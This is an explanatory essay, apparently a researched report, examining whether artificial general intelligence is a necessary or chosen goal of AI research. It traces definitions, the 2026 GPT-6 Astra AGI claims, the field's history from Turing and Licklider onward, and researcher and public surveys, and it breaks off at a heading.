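# Is artificial general intelligence a necessary goal for AI research, or a chosen one?

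## What is AGI, and what would make it a necessary goal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, planning, calculating and learning. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a chess program that may beat every human player but can do nothing else. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Today OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has AGI in its mission statement, and Google DeepMind, where Legg works, publishes frameworks for measuring progress toward it.

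People who pursue AGI often describe it as inevitable. In their view, the technology is heading there regardless, and the only open question is who will build it. Others answer that companies and researchers chose this goal and could have chosen another. Settling the disagreement requires first defining AGI and specifying what is supposed to be inevitable about it.

### Definitions that disagree

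OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, a machine that reasoned brilliantly but needed a person to direct each step would not qualify. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, objected to the economic criterion in Information Age because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in any of these could therefore change whether the same machine counts as AGI.

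In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) divide AGI into levels instead of setting a single threshold. They rate a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do that well. Level 2, "Competent AGI", does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. For example, they would compare a machine's written English only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises levels 3 to 5 as the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and above all humans. Morris and colleagues think level 2 fits most older ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's charter fits level 4 better, so two people can use "AGI" for machines two levels apart.

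*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Following a standard theory from human intelligence testing, the paper divides ability into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and counts a system that scores 100% as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Because no domain can contribute more than 10%, a model cannot make up for missing memory with superb mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation.

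ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition puts more weight on learning than on what a system already knows. A system that had absorbed every textbook would not qualify if it needed a thousand tries to pick up a card game that a child learns in five.

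People can agree on what GPT-4 and its contemporaries could do and still disagree on whether they were AGI. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, because these language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues put the same generation at level 1, "Emerging AGI", because it was general but not good enough at most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4 27% of the way to AGI.

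Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran this exercise more systematically. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against six families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the performance-based family. The result for the economic family was inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the exact count is weak evidence, but the overall result agrees with the GPT-4 case.

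### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (quoted in Reece, *Reaching AGI*, 2026), but left others to decide for themselves. Android Authority noted that OpenAI made no official declaration of AGI. When reporters asked for one, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer served as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

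Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The post, which Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* prints, mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia processors behind Astra and the 400,000 coming next. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March. That time a podcaster had offered him an unusual test, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Nvidia uses a different definition, based on top-tier scores in professional exams.

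The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It also warns against counting the achievements of several systems together. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, however, a stronger internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

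Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win, so the benchmark is directly relevant to the efficient-learning definition. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a set-up that also preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning state between requests. In that second set-up, Astra at its highest effort setting needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on that measure.

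It is debatable which of the two scores should count as Astra's. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, but they concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. ARC Prize now reports both figures, and thinks a future AGI should manage the games under the standard conditions. Progress has been fast by either measure. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists the GPT-6 family at the higher figure, shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July. By 20 November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%.

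ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. The foundation had announced at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. By contrast, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra meets the definition of AGI that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier.

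Much of this disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, which is clearly a large part of what ARC Prize meant by general intelligence. But no puzzle score can show whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work, as the charter's definition requires. OpenAI's own launch figures included 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those results are strong, but they fall well short of showing that Astra meets the charter's definition.

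What it means to call AGI necessary also depends on the definition. Under the charter's definition, it means that autonomous machines that outdo people at most jobs must come. Under ARC Prize's, it means only that machines that learn fast must come, and people could use those purely as assistants.

### What "inevitable" runs together

"AGI is inevitable" can mean at least four things:

- **Feasibility claim:** people can build AGI.
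- **Arrival claim:** someone will build AGI whatever any one person, company or state decides.
- **Form claim:** powerful AI must take the form of a general, autonomous substitute for people.
- **Goal claim:** AI research should, or must, take AGI as its guiding aim.

It is easy to argue for one of these and then help oneself to the rest. Each needs its own support.

Feasibility is the easiest claim to accept, since human brains already do what AGI is supposed to do, and machines now match them at much of it. But feasible things can go unbuilt. People first walked on the Moon in 1969, yet nobody has built a permanent base there, although for much of the time since, money has been more of an obstacle than physics. The arrival claim, that AGI will be built, therefore needs a further argument about what drives technology.

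One such argument is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Brockman came close to this view in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he endorsed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's picture of computing, in which particular methods come and go while the exponential curve continues. Yet OpenAI wrote in its 2026 principles that "society and technology co-evolve", which is close to the opposite view. Few organisations could be the "someone" in the arrival claim, because few can pay for a training run like Astra's, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas. The claim is therefore a prediction about what a handful of organisations will decide, even if they all face strong competitive pressure.

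The form claim can still be false even if AGI arrives. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate scale from performance and generality, so a system could reach "Competent AGI" and still work only under human direction. Such a system would be tool AI, which answers, predicts or assists without acting on goals of its own. An agent pursues a task over many steps and acts by itself. The charter's definition of AGI obscures this possibility because it includes the words "highly autonomous".

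A related distinction is between automation, which uses a machine to do a task in place of a person, and augmentation, which uses it to help a person do more or better work. Astra automates work when it fills in online forms and updates customer records by itself. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, uses the same model for augmentation. He told Musser that Astra does nothing he could not do on his own but does it faster, so he gets more done.

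Product decisions push a general system towards one use or the other. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI did not want separate consumer and business products: "We want to build one AGI, one system, one unified stack." This is a strategy, and a company could choose a different one.

Early decisions of this kind can become hard to reverse, even when another choice would have been as good. This is called path dependence. Brockman's example, from his years at the payments company Stripe, is that credit card networks still use a message format from the 1980s. Payments didn't require that format, but a great deal now depends on it. When his interviewer asked whether OpenAI's history was also path-dependent, Brockman answered that he saw no other way the company could have got to where it is. He may be right about OpenAI, but that would not mean AI as a whole could have developed in only one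 way, and the two claims are hard to tell apart from inside a path-dependent industry.

The goal claim can be false even if all the others are true. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models became general because their narrow training task, predicting the next word, requires so much knowledge of the world. If generality can emerge from work on something narrower, researchers might get general, autonomous systems while aiming at better translation or drug discovery. Huang says AGI has arrived, but he has also said that it should not be the industry's true goal, according to TechSpot. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) rejects the goal outright.

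A forecast that AGI will arrive is also not a reason to help build it. Attacks on hospital computers will continue whatever any one programmer decides, but that doesn't make them a goal for computer science. The forecast supports the goal only with a further premise, such as that it is better for careful people to build AGI first. OpenAI's charter makes a similar argument when it says that OpenAI must stay at the cutting edge of capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to address AGI's impact. The premise may be sound, but it is a judgement about who can be trusted and what influence a leader in the field has, and facts about the technology alone can't establish it. The charter also counts OpenAI's mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI, so even on OpenAI's terms, one can want AGI to go well without building it.

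### After AGI, superintelligence

These questions would remain even if everyone agreed tomorrow that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In remarks reported by Information Age, he said people at the company talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive task. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that OpenAI's 2026 principles give AGI less weight than its charter did. The pioneers of AGI had expected this shift. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

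All four claims also arise when the aim is superintelligence, but feasibility is harder to take for granted. The human brain shows that something can do what people do, but nothing comparable shows that a machine could far exceed the best people at nearly everything. Pocket calculators, and now Astra on its puzzles, show only that machines can exceed human performance on particular tasks. Arrival is also disputed within the industry. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, which suggests he thinks companies have some control over the pace.

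## How did matching human abilities become the aim of AI research?

In the 1950s and early 1960s, some founders of computing wanted machines that could do what people do, and others wanted machines that would help people think. If matching people was bound to become the aim, the alternatives should have failed on their merits, whereas if people chose it, there should be points where the decision could easily have gone the other way.

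### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game, so that he would not have to define "think". A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions, ideally by teleprinter. The man tries to pass as the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He forecast that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

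Turing used human likeness to avoid having to define thinking, but as a standard for machines it can reward worse performance. A computer's speed and accuracy at arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine, so Turing expected a well-programmed player to make deliberate mistakes, which would make it less useful for arithmetic. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson later called the pull towards imitating people the "Turing Trap".

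Computer hardware did not favor any particular goal for AI research. Turing explained that digital computers are universal, meaning that one of them, with enough storage and the right program, can mimic any machine that moves in steps between definite states. The same computer can do payroll and play chess. This made a thinking machine look feasible, but it also made every other use of a computer feasible.

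Turing himself made matching human abilities a goal. He hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take about sixty programmers fifty years, so he preferred to build a simple "child" machine and teach it. He suggested starting with chess, or with good sense organs and lessons in English, and thought people should try both. He said little about whether the competition would be good for people, and he offered consolation rather than a refutation to anyone who found the prospect too dreadful to believe.

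### The Dartmouth proposal

Five years later, four researchers in the United States asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study of such machines. They were John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) described two months of work by ten people, based on "the conjecture that every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The ten would try to make machines use language, form concepts, "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans", and improve themselves.

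The conjecture is a sweeping claim about what is feasible, but the work McCarthy and colleagues promised was more modest. They hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of the problems, and they listed seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons, and the role of randomness in creativity. Seven separate programs could have covered the list. The researchers did not ask for one machine with all the human abilities, and they did not discuss who would use the machines or what for. But they chose what to build from the things people can do, and later researchers continued to do so.

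In *The Dartmouth Conference*, a memoir he wrote without checking documents, McCarthy (1987) recalled asking for $15,000 and getting only $7,500. The foundation's Robert Morison had been unsure about funding such a visionary project, according to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*. The grant arrived in December, when most invitees already had summer plans. They came for short, partly overlapping stays in 1956, did no real joint work and wrote no report. Those already working on AI mostly continued as before, and those working on other things did not switch to it.

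The meeting's name had more effect than the meeting itself. McCarthy and Shannon had been editing a book of papers together, and Shannon, who didn't want to seem arrogant, ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers pedestrian. He wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" when he named the summer study, so he chose "artificial intelligence". According to Wikipedia, he also wanted to avoid having Norbert Wiener as the group's guru, or having to argue with him. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and a name taken from cybernetics would have put the new field under his influence.

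McCarthy believed it mattered that the name "artificial intelligence" stated the field's long-term goal, and he remarked that the organisations that resisted the name longest contributed little. His own account of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop makes this hard to accept in full. Only two teams arrived with results from working programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and their colleague Shaw had one that proved theorems in logic. Newell and Simon went on calling their work "complex information processing" for some years, so the most advanced group in the field made its progress without using McCarthy's name for it.

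The name did help with institutions, though MIT and IBM made opposite decisions about the aim with the same technology available to them. When McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, he was enthusiastic, and McCarthy credited the Dartmouth workshop with making the idea familiar to him. By McCarthy's account, IBM had tolerated AI without being interested in it, turned against it in 1959, and stayed hostile until about 1983.

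### Machines to amplify people

*Automata Studies*, the book that McCarthy and Shannon edited, also included a paper with a different aim. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) argued that people gained more power by learning to control energy from outside their own muscles, as with the steam engine, than the Romans could have gained by breeding stronger slaves. He wanted to amplify thought in the same way.

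Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from a set of possible ones, and that a small selection can set off a larger one. For example, a man who knows two plumbers makes a one-bit selection when he decides which to ring. His secretary then makes a 15.6-bit selection by finding that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory. In Ashby's larger example, people state what they want from an economy, such as fewer than 100,000 unemployed and at least £500 a year for every family. A machine then searches for a way of organising society that meets these conditions and stays stable. He illustrated the principle with his homeostat, a set of four interconnected boxes that kept changing its own settings, drawing on about 300,000 random combinations, until four needles came to rest in the middle.

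In Ashby's scheme, people choose the goal, and the machine then works without them on problems "beyond the human intellect". He calculated that an amplifier as strong as the ones that help our muscles would give its user an IQ of a million. Such a machine is closer to a superintelligence that carries out human instructions than to an assistant, so Ashby does not fit as the founder of the opposition to AI.

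J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist at the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wanted to keep people involved in the thinking itself. In 1957 he recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, mostly by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours making six sets of speech measurements comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He acknowledged that he had studied only himself.

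Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed to hand this clerical work to a computer that would respond while the person was still thinking. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data and display what came out. No computer of 1960 worked like this. A user might formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and receive a twenty-foot printout the following week. Licklider therefore set out what engineers would have to build first:

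- time-sharing, so that many users could split the cost of one fast machine
- larger memories that people could search by name or by pattern
- better displays, input devices and programming languages
- a network of "thinking centers", something like libraries, with lines running to individual users.

Turing's machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass as human, but Licklider wanted people and computers to work together because their abilities differ. Computers are fast and accurate at what they have been programmed to do, while people are flexible and can cope with the unforeseen, so he expected a pair to do more than either could alone.

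Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last for ever. To avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, although "the 15 may be 10 or 500". Licklider accepted something close to the claim that AGI will arrive, but he still recommended a different goal because he thought the years in between would be intellectually the most creative in history. Anyone who argues that AGI must be the aim because it is coming has to explain what was wrong with his reasoning.

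Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked out the same idea in more detail. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined the aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with his tools, language and methods. To show how much tools matter, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that he wrote more slowly, in larger and less precise letters. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would probably have kept records very differently, developed differently as a result, and experimented less with complicated ideas.

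His main illustration was an architect at a three-foot screen, with a keyboard, a pointer and a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside, and the clerk redraws it from any angle. It also works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision. Engelbart wanted to build the first prototype for computer programmers, who could use it to build better tools, then use those tools to build better ones still. This was the same cycle of improvement that the Dartmouth proposers had hoped machines would carry out on themselves, but with people taking part in each round.

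Engelbart's money came from his institute and from the Air Force, whose share the Doug Engelbart Institute describes as modest. Larger sums came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where Licklider took charge of computing research in October 1962, the month of Engelbart's report. His office, the most important funder of the decade, supported both programmes. It paid for time-sharing at MIT and Engelbart's laboratory, as well as AI research under Minsky at MIT and McCarthy at Stanford.

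The augmentation programme did very well technically. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* traces Engelbart's vision from 1951 to a public demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, where he showed the mouse, clickable links and two people editing a shared screen from different cities. In 1969 the first link of ARPA's computer network, the ancestor of the internet, connected Los Angeles to the institute where he worked. Xerox and then Apple built the mouse and the graphical screen into personal computers.

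AI research aims at matching people partly because researchers with other aims for the computer ended up in other fields. Using computers to help people think, or augmentation, was no less successful as engineering than trying to match them. But the people who pursued it came to describe their work as human–computer interaction or personal computing, and they published in other journals. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) want to bring augmentation back into AI, but still call it a minority position there.

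### The retreat to narrow AI

The first generation of AI researchers expected to succeed within decades. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, as Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* recounts. By the 1970s their funders had noticed the gap between forecasts and results. The mathematician James Lighthill severely criticised the field in a 1973 review for Britain's Science Research Council, and British support for AI shrank. In the United States, ARPA moved its money towards projects with a definite military use.

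Researchers turned to problems they could solve. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes little progress towards human-like intelligence in the following decades, but much greater progress on specific tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis and forecasting. IBM's own history fits this pattern. The company turned against AI in 1959, returned to it in the 1980s, and beat the world chess champion with its Deep Blue computer in 1997.

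Narrow AI research was easier to justify in a budget because its results could be tested and used sooner. A chess program wins or loses, and a hospital can check whether a program's diagnosis is correct. A machine that is a tenth of the way to matching people at everything may be useless.

The old aim of matching human abilities survived in researchers' private hopes and in occasional manifestos. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) treats human-level intelligence as a "north-star goal" of the field from 1955 onwards, and some researchers did keep that goal alive. In 2005, for example, Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test" that measures progress by the share of human jobs machines can do acceptably. But Nilsson was criticizing his field as much as speaking for it. Researchers' everyday work had drifted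 far from the dreams they professed, and that work is the better guide to what a field is aiming at.

### A new name and two companies

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise the balance between military powers. Gubrud argued that rivals would feel pressure to build up their arsenals first and perhaps to strike first, and that wage labour would no longer be an organising principle of the world economy. He used the term for systems that could rival or surpass the human brain and replace it in essentially any industrial or military operation, but he didn't suggest that anyone should try to build them.

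The people who made AGI a goal had not read him. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to "strong AI", partly because "strong AI" implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and partly because philosophers already used that term for a claim about machines having minds. He remembers the book coming out in 2005, but the publisher dates it to 2007.

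Goertzel also complained about the word "artificial", since AGI "isn't just about building systems to be our tools". Licklider and Engelbart, by contrast, had wanted to build tools. The name AGI revived the older, more ambitious reading of Dartmouth and attached it to a small community with its own conferences.

That community also had its own designs. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes several, such as NARS, which reasons from incomplete knowledge, and Hyperon, which combines logic, neural networks and a web of stored knowledge. None of them led to ChatGPT. Bennett acknowledges that recent progress has come mostly from making neural networks bigger. In 2017, Google researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so the method came largely from outside the community that had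 kept the aim alive.

Legg, who linked the book to the industry, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco on approaches to building AGI. According to a profile carried by SPE, an engineers' society, he stalled before saying the term aloud. Most AI researchers at the time worked on discrete tasks such as recognising photos or translating. Private investors, including the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, provided DeepMind's early funding, and Google bought the company in 2014. In a 2022 statement quoted by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, DeepMind's long-term aim was still to "solve intelligence" by developing AGI.

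OpenAI began partly as an answer to DeepMind. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later disclosed in court, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. His case for building AI therefore relied on both the expectation that someone would build it anyway and the premise that it mattered who did so first. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. The announcement used the term "human-level AI", and "AGI" entered OpenAI's statement of its mission with the charter of April 2018.

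### Choice or standing attraction?

For some three decades most of the field worked on narrower problems and produced a great deal, which is good evidence that AI research can do without the aim of matching human abilities. The revival of that aim also depended on very few people. Legg worked for Goertzel, suggested the title of his book and then co-founded DeepMind, and DeepMind's sale to Google helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. These people did not each conclude independently that AGI was the right goal, and with a little less luck the companies might have formed around something else.

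Still, the aim has come back too often to be an accident. McCarthy became interested in intelligent machines in 1949, a year before Turing's paper. Gubrud and Legg separately came up with the term "artificial general intelligence". A charitable foundation, the Pentagon, venture capitalists and Google have all funded the work, and they had little else in common. The most likely reason is that people are the only working example of general intelligence. Anyone who wants a general machine will compare it with a person, and funders can easily understand the comparison. But the aim would appeal to people whatever computers were good at, so its appeal doesn't support technological determinism.

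The order of events helps to separate the two explanations. If technical progress had produced the aim, the aim should have returned after the breakthroughs. But Legg suggested the name around 2002 and helped to found DeepMind in 2010, before the 2012 image-recognition result that convinced most researchers of the power of large neural networks. Large-scale funding came only after there was evidence. Google bought DeepMind weeks after the company had shown a program that learned on its own to play Atari video games.

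A few determined people can take up the aim of matching human abilities at almost any time, but whether funders join them depends largely on results. The aim lapsed in the 1970s because the machines disappointed their funders. The machines of 2026 are not disappointing theirs, which is a problem for those who hope the aim will lapse again.

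## Do AI researchers agree that AGI should be the aim?

A few founders and their funders made AGI an aim again. Most AI researchers had little say in that, and in surveys the majority have put another goal first. About half still expect AGI to come, but researchers can expect it without wanting it to be the field's main goal.

### Surveys of researchers

Critics of AGI like to quote a figure from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, reports that 77% of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit "over the direct pursuit of AGI", while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. AAAI (2025) surveyed its wider community for a report on the future of the field, for which it also convened 24 experienced researchers.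 The survey received 475 replies, 67% from academics and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

The choice was lopsided because hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and OpenAI would presumably say that it is both pursuing AGI and keeping that balance acceptable. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI figure may reflect the views of far fewer than 475 people.

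Other answers in the same survey make the 77% look less like a rejection of human-level machines. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 47% considered a focus on human-level reasoning essential for AI research, and another 41.6% considered it valuable. For reasoning in particular domains, the figures were 42.8% and 49.6%. Respondents did not have to choose between the two, and most evidently wanted both. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82% wanted any AGI developed by private companies to be under public control.

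Among AAAI's respondents, 76% also thought that scaling up current approaches, which mostly means using bigger neural networks, more data and more computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning that it would use explicit rules and logic, as older AI programs did.

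That scepticism looks much weaker now that large-scale training has produced GPT-6 Astra and its results on ARC Prize's games. Anyone who expected large neural networks to stall in 2025 was wrong. A defender of the 76% could still fairly say that companies did more than scale, since they also trained models to reason at length before answering, and that no agreed test shows that AGI has arrived. Some of the 77% might also answer differently today, because people who think a goal is out of reach have an extra reason not to pursue it.

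In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger group whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI, and they analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of the number invited. Among respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, so some respondents may have agreed only that people can build it, and others that somebody certainly will.

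Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to agree that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". The survey doesn't establish which belief comes first. Expecting AGI may make people want it sooner, or wanting it may make them more inclined to expect it. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who rejected inevitability). Those who rejected inevitability worried more about hype (10%, against 2%).

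Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Asked how governments should change their funding, they tended to favour healthcare and education over military AI. One respondent complained that AI "focuses on the wrong goals", because it helped with intellectual tasks when the respondent wanted help with the laundry. Yet 87% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey.

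Researchers may since have become more cautious. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. In AAAI's survey, less than two years earlier, 70% opposed a pause. The questions differ too much to be sure that opinion has changed so sharply, because slowing is milder than pausing, and a researcher could want frontier companies to slow down while wanting AI research in general to carry on.

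### Polls of the public

Pollsters have also asked Americans whether companies should build such machines, and the answers depend heavily on the options offered. In September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. That month, another firm, Data for Progress, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

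Fewer people support a ban when they can choose something milder. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety standards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative was no regulation, they preferred a temporary ban by 63% to 17%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September that people favored slowing AI development but not stopping it.

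The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It asked separately about "expert-level" AI, which is close to AGI, and "superhuman" AI. For expert-level AI, 17% said nobody should ever develop it, which suggests that perhaps a fifth of Americans would refuse AGI outright. Another 40% wanted to halt development until someone proves it controllable and safe. The institute's headline figure of 64% for superhuman AI combines those who said "never" with those who said "not until it is proven safe". Only 5% wanted either kind as quickly as possible.

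Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 71% of Americans supported government regulation that slows AI development, yet 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the wording must have changed some answers. The same survey found that 63% supported banning AGI that is smarter than humans, in a question that included no milder alternative.

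The poll with the soundest sample measured views on the speed of AI development, not its goal. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruits by random selection. Of these, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Someone who thinks AI is developing too quickly could still want AGI eventually. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) addresses goals more directly, with a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, who did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable.

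Preferences like these count against the claim that AI research *must* aim at AGI, since thousands of people do AI research while wanting something else from it. They don't settle whether the field *should* aim at AGI, because majorities can misjudge what is worth pursuing, as when most AI researchers underrated neural networks until 2012. They also cannot show whether AGI is feasible, and they do little to show whether it will arrive, since a handful of companies could build it against the wishes of most researchers and most voters.

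### Six traps

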